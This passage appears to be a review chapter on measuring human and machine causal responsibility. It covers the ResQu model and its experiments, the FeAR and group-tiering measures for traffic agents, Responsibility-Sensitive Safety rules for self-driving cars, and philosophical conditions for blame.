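In the main calculation, one object in five is a target, and the person's and the machine's sensitivities each range from 0.6 to 3. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share falls below 20%. The share is close to 0% when the machine is more than three times as sensitive as the person, and close to 100% when the person is more than three times as sensitive as the machine. If both are equally good, the share is about 40% to 60%. It is higher if both are equally poor, because a poor machine gives little help even to a poor judge.

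The person's share also depends on how the person and the machine weigh the two kinds of mistake. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the person and they use similar criteria, the person's share is under 10%. If their criteria differ by more than a factor of ten, the share rises to 40% or 50%, because a sensible operator relies less on a machine with different priorities.

The calculation gives the same share whether the weapon fires only if the operator approves (a human "in the loop") or fires unless the operator objects (a human "on the loop"). Douer and Meyer infer that the difference between the two is not always as large as people think. This holds for an ideal operator, who makes the same decision in both designs. But the model leaves out time, so it doesn't cover an operator who freezes or is called away, which prevents the shot in the first design and allows it in the second.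 The calculation also uses assumed sensitivities, not measurements of an actual weapon.

### What people did in the laboratory

Real operators may not behave like the ideal one. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the share the model predicts with the share they computed from people's behaviour and with how much people felt they had contributed. (The formula printed there subtracts H(X) where it should subtract H(Y), evidently a slip.)

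In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether to accept or reject the item it represented. Defective items made up 40% of the total and tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Half the participants had an easy version of the task (d′ = 2.3) and half a hard one (d′ = 1). Everyone did 100 trials with each of two systems, one of which classified 69% of items correctly and the other 87%.

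In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with help from systems that had a sensitivity of 2.3. One system's criterion suited the participants' payoffs. The other system's criterion was extremely cautious, so it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones.

| Experiment | Participants' task | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
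| 1 | Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | Hard | Suited to the payoffs | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | Hard | Extremely cautious | 73% | 85% |

Across these six conditions, Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares. This is good evidence that the model correctly predicts when people will contribute more or less, but it doesn't show that the values agree. The predictions range from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares range only from 43% to 85%. People with the hard task and an accurate system took more than three times the share they should have.

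They also did worse as a result. In the first experiment, these participants and their system together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured squares. Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overestimating their own ability, as earlier studies had also found. Some of the 46% was therefore interference, much like the random departures in the alarm example.

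The measure of felt responsibility was participants' rating, on a seven-point scale, of how much they had relied on themselves rather than on the system. In the first experiment, those with the hard task averaged 2.5 with the accurate system and 4.3 with the less accurate one. Those with the easy task averaged 3.9 and 4.9. Across the six conditions, the ratings correlated at 0.94 with the measured shares, but the ratings seemed to depend more on how good participants thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

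Participants also rated whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process", and those with the hard task and the accurate system gave an average rating of 4.3. Douer and Meyer treat this as a rating of another person's responsibility and find that, after rescaling, it follows the same pattern as the ratings people gave themselves. But this question was about responsibility, while the questions people answered about themselves were about reliance and contribution, so participants may simply have thought that someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

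Most of the participants were engineering undergraduates, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Few inspectors, doctors or soldiers get such prompt feedback, and those who don't may find it harder to learn how much to trust a system.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) tested whether observers judge responsibility differently from the people doing a task. In each pair of participants, one did a decision task with an automated aid while the other watched, and each pair used two systems of different ability. Performers and observers gave broadly similar assessments of the person, the system and the person's share of responsibility. But performers tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations, while observers took too little account of how good the system was.

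### The dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory stores milk in 30 containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

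The sensors are still far more reliable than the operator's memory. Each container produces an average of 4.8 true alerts a day and 0.00123 false ones, so an alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that without the sensor they could tell whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes a container still holds milk, an alert has a 99.775% chance of being correct.

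Flushing a container that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels, and walking over to check one that turns out to be empty costs about 750 shekels in lost production. After an alert, the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for flushing, so the cheapest policy is to obey every alert and flush. An operator who does this adds nothing to what the sensor indicates, so H(X | Y) and the operator's share are both 0.

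Douer and colleagues then gave three fault scenarios to five people at the factory: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. In the first scenario, an operator obeys a false alert about a container that the supervisor filled half an hour earlier, and milk worth 10,000 shekels is lost. The control-room operator who answered the questionnaire gave the operator in the scenario low responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator in the scenario fully responsible, and the other three gave similar ratings.

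In the second scenario, the container was filled some hours earlier and the loss is 2,000 shekels. The supervisor and both managers now assigned only partial responsibility. The alert was more plausible this time and the loss was smaller, so we can't tell from the answers which difference mattered. In the third, the operator doubts an alert that is in fact correct and goes to check, which costs 750 shekels. This is the only scenario in which he departs from the cheapest policy, yet most of the five thought he had acted properly. The supervisor, the financial officer and the line worker still held him responsible for the loss.

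Douer and colleagues take the gap between 0 and these ratings as a sign that managers may unfairly blame operators who rightly trusted a machine. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* raises a similar worry about drivers. Douer and colleagues call the five answers anecdotal, but the comparison has problems besides the small number of answers.

The question was how far the operator was "responsible for the losses", which people could easily take to be about his duties or about blame. Douer and colleagues recognise that someone can have zero causal responsibility and full role responsibility. The model also gives the operator only two options, flushing and checking. The supervisor pointed out a third, calling him back to ask. Milk lasts about four hours in a container, so an alert after half an hour was far more suspicious than usual, and the person who knew that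 was close by. The 0 is an average over all alerts for an ideal operator, so it doesn't show that this operator could have done nothing useful that morning.

### Judging one past event

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that an average can't be computed from a single event. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems, and whose chief executive resigned. Such systems also produce many false alarms, so ignoring a warning that turns out to be right is not always a mistake.

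For repeated past interactions, they still use the original formula, applied to what actually happened. For a single event in which the person chose the action, they propose two other measures. The first is the person's share in the information behind the decision:

Resp(xₐ) = D(xₐ, xₐₛ) / [D(xₐ, xₐₛ) + D(xₐ, xₐₕ)]

Here xₐₛ is the set of probabilities a rational person would hold using only the machine's information, xₐₕ is the set using only their own observations, and xₐ is the set using both. D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 1. The person's share is high if the combined judgment is close to what their own observations suggest.

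In their worked example, one item in five is a signal, and the system (d′ = 2.0) is a better detector than the person (d′ = 1.5). The system reports a signal, which by itself would make the probability of one 72%. The person has seen strong evidence of noise, which by itself would make it 1%, and combining the two gives 8%. The distance from the combined judgment to the system's is 0.58 and the distance to the person's is 0.16, so the person's share is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 79%. The person supplied most of the information in this case despite being the weaker detector.

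The second measure concerns how reasonable the chosen action was. If U is the expected payoff of an action given everything the person knew:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, a false acceptance loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. With a signal probability of 8%, accepting the item has an expected value of −8.4 and rejecting it 7.6. The person rejects the item, which was a signal, and loses 20 points. The reasonableness score is still 1, because rejecting had the higher expected value.

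Separating the quality of a decision from its result is sensible, and the dairy managers would have benefited from doing it. The exact score is less useful. Douer and Meyer note that it is nearly always close to 0 or 1 and attribute this to the exponential function, but it also depends on the unit of payoff. In the example, accepting the item scores practically 0, but the same choice scores about 0.2 if we count payoffs in tens of shekels instead of shekels. Reasonableness is also closer to what a court examines when deciding whether someone was careless. It is not a causal notion, so combining it with the first measure would mix two senses of responsibility.

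### When the evidence arrives over time

A doctor watching a monitor or a driver approaching a junction receives new evidence from moment to moment and may change their mind. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) drop the assumption that conditions stay the same. They use the idea of causation strength to model the automation's influence on the person's decision, then derive the person's causal responsibility from that influence.

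In Saad and Meyer's test case, a person sorts something into one of two categories while the evidence changes. They find that only highly sensitive automation influences the person much, and that even excellent automation is unlikely to change the initial view of someone who is also highly sensitive. The result depends heavily on the person's own ability, which fatigue can reduce. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff". A share of responsibility calculated for an alert operator at the start of a shift may therefore not hold at the end.

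### Does a human in the loop have a real share?

Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop does not by itself give that person a real share in the outcome, and they propose ResQu to measure how meaningful the person's control is. The conclusion is right and hardly needs the experiments. They cite an operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise a shot every time a light comes on, with no information that could justify refusing. They see a similar danger in European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". A bank could appear to comply by having an employee approve whatever the scoring system recommends.

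They also make a stronger claim, that a small human share is almost inevitable once machines are much better than people. They think society will have to choose between letting such systems act alone and limiting their use, because keeping people involved would probably only satisfy regulators. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Participants whose predicted share was 12% had shares of 43% and 46%, although this made them less accurate. The prediction also assumes that the person and the machine have similar priorities.

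Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that people have a significant share of causal responsibility when they have information the machine lacks. A loan officer who sees only the system's score can add little to it. If she also interviews applicants, she may learn things that were never entered into the system, and her share could be substantial even if the system is very good.

A low share is also a poor reason to remove someone whose job is to deal with the unexpected. ResQu relies on stable, known probabilities, but designers often keep people in the loop to handle failures that nobody has seen before. An operator who overrides the alarm once in a thousand cases may have a share of only 0.01, but if she is right each time, each override prevents an accident that would happen without her.

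## How is causal responsibility measured when agents share physical space?

Many of the measures so far compare an act with what would have happened without it. This was simple with the two shooters, because either could have held fire. But George and colleagues point out that nobody in traffic has the option of doing nothing. To measure how much difference a driver's action made, we have to decide which other action to compare it with.

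### Counting safe moves

In the 2023 version of FeAR, the measure based on lost safe moves, agents move simultaneously on a grid. Each agent has 17 possible moves: it can stay put or go one to four cells up, down, left or right. A move is feasible if it doesn't lead to a collision with another agent or the edge of the map.

To score agent i's effect on agent j, we count j's feasible moves twice. The first count, n_actual, takes everyone else's moves as they were. For the second, n_baseline, we replace i's move with a baseline action. Then:

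FeAR(i on j) = (n_baseline − n_actual) / (n_baseline + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and any result below −1 counts as −1.

If the score is positive, i left j with fewer safe moves than the baseline would have, and George and colleagues call i's action assertive. If it is negative, i left j with more, and they call the action courteous. A score of 1 means j had no safe move left, so they hold i completely responsible for j's state. What j actually did doesn't affect the score, because the count covers everything j could have done.

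The baseline is the Move de Rigueur, a default action that some norm prescribes for each agent. The agents must all know their defaults, and there must be no collisions if everyone follows them. Agents are free to depart from their defaults, and the score measures the effect of doing so. An agent that follows its default scores 0 by definition.

Each agent also gets a score for itself, which is the proportion of its safe moves that remain after everyone else has acted, compared with a case in which all the others follow their defaults. The maximum score is 1.

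### Two agents in a lane

Suppose agent 1 is on the left of a lane and agent 2 is on the right, with one empty cell between them. The baseline for both is to stay put. If agent 1 stays, agent 2 has six safe moves: one cell left, staying, or one to four cells right. If agent 1 instead steps right into the gap, agent 2 can no longer step left. Agent 2 then has five safe moves, so agent 1's score is (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17.

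Agent 2 steps right at the same time, away from agent 1. This gives agent 1 five safe moves instead of four, so agent 2's score is (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25. Agent 1 was assertive and agent 2 was courteous.

Now suppose that cars in this lane are expected to keep moving, and the baseline is a move of two cells to the right. That move would have taken agent 1 into agent 2's cell and left agent 2 with only four safe moves. Agent 1's actual step of one cell leaves five, so its score is now (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25.

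| Baseline for both agents | Agent 1's step towards agent 2 | Agent 2's step away from agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Move one cell right | 0 | 0 |
| Move two cells right | −0.25 | 0.17 |

The agents move the same way in every row. Agent 1 counts as pushing forward if cars should stand still and as holding back if they should move fast, so the number depends on a norm. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality also brings norms into causation, but here the norm is a single stated action, which makes it easier to inspect and dispute.

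The score of the automated car that brakes for a child also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is to keep going at the same speed, the sudden stop takes options away from the driver behind, and the car gets a positive score. But if the baseline is to stop for children, a car that stops exactly as prescribed scores 0, even if the driver behind runs into it. People who disagree about whether the car should have braked so hard will also disagree about the baseline, and calculating FeAR won't resolve that disagreement.

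In another version of the lane example, the agents step towards each other and collide in the middle cell. With "stay" as the baseline, agent 1 scores 0.17 and agent 2 scores 0.25. Agent 1 also scored 0.17 when agent 2 moved away and there was no collision. Both steps pass the but-for test for the collision, but FeAR measures only lost options, whether or not a collision follows. George and colleagues accept that a positive score doesn't imply a collision, and say that if one does happen, the score indicates an agent's share of responsibility. "Share" is misleading because each score is a proportion of the other agent's options, so the two scores aren't parts of one total.

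### A third agent changes the score

At an intersection, agent 1 follows agent 2 from the left while agent 3 crosses from above. The baseline for everyone is to stay. George and colleagues compare five versions of the encounter:

| What happens | Agent 1's score on agent 2 | Agent 3's score on agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 approaches slowly, and nobody collides | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Agent 1 speeds up and hits agent 2 from behind | 0.7 | 0.6 |
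| Agent 1 speeds up, and agent 2 moves one cell forward to safety | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Agent 1 speeds up, and agent 2 moves two cells forward and collides with agent 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| As in the row above, but agent 3 stays, and nobody collides | 0.4 | 0 |

In the last two rows agent 1 does the same thing, but its score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 because agent 3 has left agent 2 more room. This is partly reasonable, since crowding someone who is already hemmed in does more harm than crowding someone with space to escape. But the agents move simultaneously, so agent 1 could not have known what agent 3 would do, and a fine based on the score would depend partly on agent 3's behavior.

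An agent between two others can also have a different score towards each. When agent 2 moves two cells forward, it is courteous to agent 1 and assertive towards agent 3. George and colleagues note that a different baseline could give one road priority over the other, as real intersections often do.

Safe movement can also produce a high score. George and colleagues generated 10,000 random arrangements of four agents in a lane and looked for the one with the strongest mutual influence. In it, all four agents were moving forward, each pressing the agents in front and making room for those behind, and nobody collided. With "stay" as the baseline, a well-spaced convoy can score much like a group of reckless drivers. The scores can help investigators find cases where agents' moves depended heavily on one another, but someone still has to examine what happened in each case.

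### From the grid to continuous movement

Real cars move continuously rather than cell by cell. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* therefore defines an action as an acceleration, with a size and a direction, that an agent holds constant for a short time. Because there are infinitely many accelerations to count, the method divides their range into small patches and marks a patch as feasible only if every acceleration in it avoids a collision. The total size of the feasible patches then replaces the number of safe moves in the formula.

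In the main example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down to let it through. The baseline is for both to keep their current speed and direction. The robot's action leaves the pedestrian with 30% less feasible space than the baseline would, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian's action leaves the robot with 10% more feasible space than the baseline would, so the pedestrian scores −0.1.

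The paper then presents twelve test cases of conflict over space, such as one agent following another, crossing its path or meeting it head-on. Three of them involve a follower and a leader. When the follower slows down and the leader speeds up, each scores −0.1. When the follower accelerates instead, it scores 0.5, because the leader can no longer slow down safely. In the third case, the leader brakes lightly while the follower accelerates, and they collide. The leader scores 0.2 and the follower still scores 0.5.

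The paper suggests using these scores to divide the cost of the damage to each vehicle. For the follower's car, the leader's score is 0.2 and the follower's score for itself is 0.8. For the leader's car, each agent's score is 0.5. This division works with two agents because a positive score and the other agent's score for itself add up to 1, but with more agents the scores may not add up to 1. At the intersection on the grid, agents 1 and 3 scored 0.7 and 0.6 on agent 2, which already adds up to 1.3 times the cost of the damage.

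Some results contradict the usual association of speed with aggression. In one case where two paths cross, an agent that slows down scores 0.1 because it stays in the other's way for longer, while one that speeds up and clears the crossing scores −0.2. Two agents that accelerate past each other on parallel paths score 0.2 and 0.1, although they were never going to collide and so time to collision, a common safety measure in traffic research, is undefined. Walls raise the scores because an agent with few options loses a larger proportion of them when another agent removes one.

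The paper also tests different baselines in a scenario where a single agent meets a pair coming the other way. The scores are negative if the norm is to hold one's course and everyone gives way, and positive if the norm is to give way and everyone holds their course. If the norm is to move left, one of the pair gets a positive score for stepping aside to the right, even though this is also a way of yielding.

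One result from this test reveals a problem with the method, which can make an agent look assertive because its default action would have caused a crash. All three agents swerve left and nobody crashes, but the lone agent gets a positive score for its effect on the first member of the pair. Its default was to go straight on, and given what the others were doing, it would then have hit the second member and stopped them partway. By swerving, it left the second member free to get in the first's way. The defaults are supposed to be free of collisions, but this is only certain if everyone follows them, and the formula switches one agent at a time to its default.

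An agent can also use FeAR to compare actions before it moves. In an example with eight interacting agents, the paper scores each acceleration available to one agent, assuming that this agent predicts the others' moves correctly. Most choices are courteous to some agents and assertive towards others, so the agent needs a way to combine the scores. It could minimise the average score, or minimise the highest one to protect whoever is worst affected. Different rules can lead to very different choices, so a designer who wants a car to act responsibly has to decide how to weigh one road user against another as well as which baseline to use.

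### When two agents block the same move

In the last of the twelve test cases, two agents close in on a third from opposite sides and leave it no safe action. Both score 0 because if either had followed its default, the other would still have hit the third agent. This is a case of overdetermination, and the but-for test fails in such cases for the same reason.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, deal with it by scoring groups. They replace the actions of everyone in a group G with their baselines at the same time:

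FeAR(G on j) = (n_G-baseline − n_actual) / (n_G-baseline + ε)

In one example, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians on a grid, with "stay" as the baseline. The robot and pedestrian 7 each block the same two moves of pedestrian 2. If only one of them had stayed, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each scores 0 individually. If both had stayed, pedestrian 2 would have had two more safe moves, so the pair has a positive score.

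George and colleagues call such a case a causal responsibility gap, in which a group is causally responsible but no member is by itself. Unlike the moral responsibility gaps described earlier, this gap is a defect in the individual scores, and a better measure can remove it. The aim is to find the smallest groups that made a difference, because holding everyone nearby responsible would lead to the opposite error, a responsibility glut, in which too many agents are held responsible.

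To do this, they distinguish several ways in which agents can restrict another agent:

- Solo influence: an agent has a positive score by itself.
- Coupled influence: the members of a group each score 0, but the group has a positive score.
- Mediated influence: an agent scores 0 by itself but raises the score of a group that already has a positive one.
- Mediated coupled influence: a group adds to another group's score, although no member of it would do so alone.

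A small example with three agents contains the first three kinds of influence. Agent 1 alone blocks one of agent 2's moves, so it has solo influence on agent 2. Agents 1 and 3 both block another of agent 2's moves, so agent 3 makes a difference only if we also change what agent 1 did, and its influence is mediated. Agents 1 and 2 have coupled influence on agent 3.

The tiering algorithm uses these distinctions to rank agents by their influence on a given agent:

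1. Remove every agent with a negative individual score.
2. Test the remaining agents singly, then in pairs, then in larger groups. Put those with a positive score in the top tier and take them out of the search.
3. Set everyone in the top tier to their baselines and search the remaining agents for any who raise the score further. They form the second tier.
4. Repeat until nobody adds anything.

In one example with seven agents, agent 6 restricts agent 1 on its own, and agents 2 and 3 do so as a pair, so these three share the top tier. Agent 4 adds to the restriction once those three are at their baselines, and agents 5 and 7 together add to it after that. The resulting ranking is 6 ~ 2 ~ 3 > 4 > 5 ~ 7, where ~ marks a tie.

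The order of the tiers rests on an intuition that mediated influence should rank below the influence that mediates it. In the small example, agents 1 and 3 contribute equally to blocking the second move. Agent 1 ranks higher because it also blocks another move, which seems fair. But the tiers don't measure how much higher agent 1 should rank, so they can't be used directly to divide a cost.

In the robot example, the robot counts as assertive towards only three pedestrians under the individual scores, but towards all seven under the group scores. For two of the pedestrians, nobody counts as assertive under the individual scores.

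George and colleagues then simulated eight agents at an intersection in three scenarios. In the Aggressive scenario, agents started in random places and pushed across. In the Directed scenario, they started on the left, crossed gently to the right and then slowed down. In the Random scenario, they started in the same places as in Directed but moved in any direction. Each scenario had 250 cases, from 50 simulations of five rounds each. Additional assertive agents showed up in the group scores most often in Aggressive and least often in Random. There were also more of them when the other agents were close to the one affected, as we would expect if the extra influence comes from agents blocking the same moves.

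They also compared the tiers with rankings based on the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds to every possible group. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way. In the robot example, the tiers and the Shapley rankings agreed closely, with values from 0.93 to 1. Rankings based on individual scores agreed with the Shapley rankings much less consistently, with values from 0.22 to 1 for the six agents where a comparison was possible. In the randomised simulations too, the tiers and the Shapley rankings were closer to each other than either was to the individual rankings.

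The main advantage of the tiers is that they may need less computing. A Shapley value requires a score for every possible group, which is 2ᵏ groups for k agents, or 128 for seven. The tiering algorithm can often skip many of them. George and colleagues suggest using the algorithm to find the assertive agents, then using Shapley values to divide penalties among them. The close agreement between the two rankings shows that little is lost by using tiers instead of Shapley values. But because both rankings come from the same group scores, their agreement does not show that either identifies the agents people would hold responsible.

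### Judging by rules instead

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a rival approach, starts from five common-sense rules for drivers instead of measuring influence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driving technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under the rules, drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should be careful where they can't see well, and they should avoid any accident that they can avoid without causing another.

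Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the first rule into a minimum distance between two cars driving in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is 0. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear driver's response time is ρ, during which the rear car might accelerate at a rate of up to a. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

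Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. With these values, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the safe distance is about 34 metres. Increasing the response time ρ to one second raises the safe distance to 56.5 metres.

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the situation is dangerous, and each car has a "proper response". The rear car must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over, and the front car must not brake harder than b_max. If they collide, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible. If the driver behind our automated car was only 25 metres back at 72 km/h and did not brake to widen the gap, he is responsible for the collision. But if he kept a gap of just over 34 metres and the automated car braked at 10 m/s², he might hit it even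 though he responded properly. The automated car would then be responsible, because it braked harder than b_max.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car responds properly, no collisions will occur on roads covered by their definitions. At least one party to any such collision must therefore have broken a rule, so under the assumptions of RSS someone is responsible for every accident. Hasuo compares the rules to contracts between road users and notes that they define the limits of manufacturers' responsibility, since a car that follows them is not responsible for an accident. This gives RSS a large practical advantage over FeAR, which offers no such guarantee.

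However, breaking a rule is different from causing an outcome. If the front driver brakes far too hard and the rear driver responds a moment too late, both have broken a rule, even if a prompt response would not have prevented the crash. RSS also treats responsibility as a yes-or-no question, whereas FeAR measures it by degree. The 2025 paper on FeAR also argues that RSS can hold a driver responsible for breaking a rule in a way that helped other road users, whereas FeAR would count the same action as courteous towards them. RSS does require evasive manoeuvres in some situations, which weakens the objection, but these must stay within the basic rules.

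Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly answer the earlier objection about human drivers' limits by allowing different values for people and machines, such as a longer response time for people. They want regulators to help set these values because each involves a trade-off. If b_max were infinite, for example, every driver would have to treat the car in front as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. As with the Move de Rigueur, the result depends on first deciding what drivers may expect of each other.

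FeAR could use RSS's proper response as its baseline, and would then measure the effect of departing from that norm. RSS is still in use, and *ScenePilot* (2026) describes it as widely adopted but deliberately conservative. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it from one vehicle's point of view because that vehicle cannot control the others.

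### What FeAR leaves out

FeAR covers a single moment and leaves out how the agents got there. A driver who has tailgated someone for a kilometre and then eases off can score as courteous, because easing off leaves the car in front more room than keeping the same speed would. George and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account would need to include past actions. They also exclude what the agents knew and intended, so the score is the same whether a driver cut someone off on purpose or never saw them.

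FeAR also gives all safe moves equal weight. Blocking a driver's only comfortable way out counts the same as blocking a violent swerve she would never have made. The 2025 paper allows stricter definitions of a feasible action, for example by excluding near-collisions or breaches of traffic rules. This would remove some unrealistic options, but the rest would still count equally. The continuous version also treats agents as points that can accelerate in any direction, which suits pedestrians better than cars.

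Computation time is another obstacle. It grows exponentially with the number of agents in the 2023 version, and the continuous version is also too slow for a moving car. George and colleagues suggest training a machine-learning model to approximate the scores. RSS is easier to use on the road because its conditions depend only on current positions and speeds. Hasuo describes using a complex controller to drive the car and a simpler one to take over when the car is about to break an RSS condition.

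Both approaches need someone to specify in advance what each road user should do. Hasuo expects that writing a comprehensive set of RSS rules will take enormous effort, because each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof. For FeAR, George and colleagues concede that some defaults may be impossible to set beforehand, because circumstances are unknown or people behave unpredictably. A default must also suit the place and the people there. Standing still is fine in a supermarket aisle but dangerous in a fast lane, and driving straight through an intersection would be the wrong default where drivers have learned to stop.

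## What must be added to causation before someone can be blamed?

Philosophers usually add two conditions to causation before they blame someone for an outcome. The control condition requires that the person acted freely, and the epistemic condition requires that she was aware of certain things when she acted. Many also require that she had an alternative and that her action was wrong.

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses the example of John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Pressing the button was wrong because it harmed Mary for no good reason. If John had instead knocked her over to save her from a bullet, there would be nothing to blame him for.

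Some philosophers think we can blame someone for an act that isn't wrong. On their view, John would still be blameworthy if he tried to hurt Mary this way and the button turned out to be a light switch, because he did what he believed was wrong. But we could blame him only for trying, since he wouldn't have broken her arm.

### What the person knew

Whether John can be blamed depends partly on his awareness of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow and what else he could have done. Philosophers disagree about the details of each. Some think John must have believed that the act was wrong, while others think it is enough that he knew it would hurt Mary. Some think he must have expected a broken arm, while others think he need only have expected that someone might get hurt.

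Awareness here usually means true belief, which is less than knowledge. In an example from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he doesn't know that the powder is arsenic. But he correctly believes it is, which seems enough to make him a murderer. The belief also doesn't always have to be in the person's mind at the time. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy.

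Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. Suppose John mistook the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the booklet that explained the equipment. Philosophers call throwing it away a benighting act, an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that something they do later is wrong. A driver commits one if she dismisses the screen listing the conditions in which her car's automated steering fails. Most philosophers accept that we can blame such people for the later harm, but only because we can blame them for the earlier act.

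This creates a regress. If blame requires awareness, John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he realised at the time that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he didn't, we have to find an even earlier act for which he was to blame. Michael Zimmerman and others conclude that people are blameworthy much less often than we think. Their opponents reply that someone can be to blame for what they could and should have known, even if they were never aware of it. This dispute matters a great deal for users of automated systems, since hardly anyone who clicks past a warning thinks at that moment that they are doing wrong.

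### Could the person have done otherwise?

We usually excuse people who had no choice, such as someone forced by a bully to steal a colleague's lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses the underlying principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that people can be morally responsible for what they did even if they could not have done otherwise. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to do something and will use a threat, hypnosis or direct control of his brain to make him do it if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but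 Frankfurt argues that he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what he did. On this account, coercion excuses people when it explains why they acted, but a lack of alternatives does not excuse them by itself.

Suppose the driver of an automated car deliberately swerves towards a cyclist, and a faulty steering system would have made the same swerve if he hadn't. The fault doesn't excuse him, because it had nothing to do with his swerve.

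The main reply is a dilemma that Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggests a twitch in Jones's face. If the sign guarantees the decision, something earlier determined it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have changed his mind, so he had an alternative. Either way, Jones isn't both clearly responsible and clearly without alternatives.

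Frankfurt's defenders have answers to both halves. John Martin Fischer replies that even if determinism would excuse Jones, Black's idle presence would not, so the lack of alternatives that Black creates is still irrelevant to blame. Derk Pereboom changes the sign that would trigger the intervention. His character Joe is about to cheat on his taxes and could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. If one did, a device in his brain would make him cheat. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats on his own. Nothing determined his decision, but he could not have decided to pay.

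The dispute is unsettled, but it mainly concerns decisions. Outcomes that several parties bring about together are easier to judge. Neither of the two shooters could have prevented the man's death, but both seem responsible for it, and each had the alternative of holding fire. The formal definitions need to count people as responsible in such cases, and some do this better than others.

### Blame as a raised chance of harm

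Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build on the structural causal models described earlier. They compare the agent's act, a, with each other act, a′, that was available:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

The probabilities are those that apply before the agent acts, so δ is how much more likely the outcome was to follow from a than from a′. The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is then:

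δ(a, a′) × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act to the agent, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. A larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

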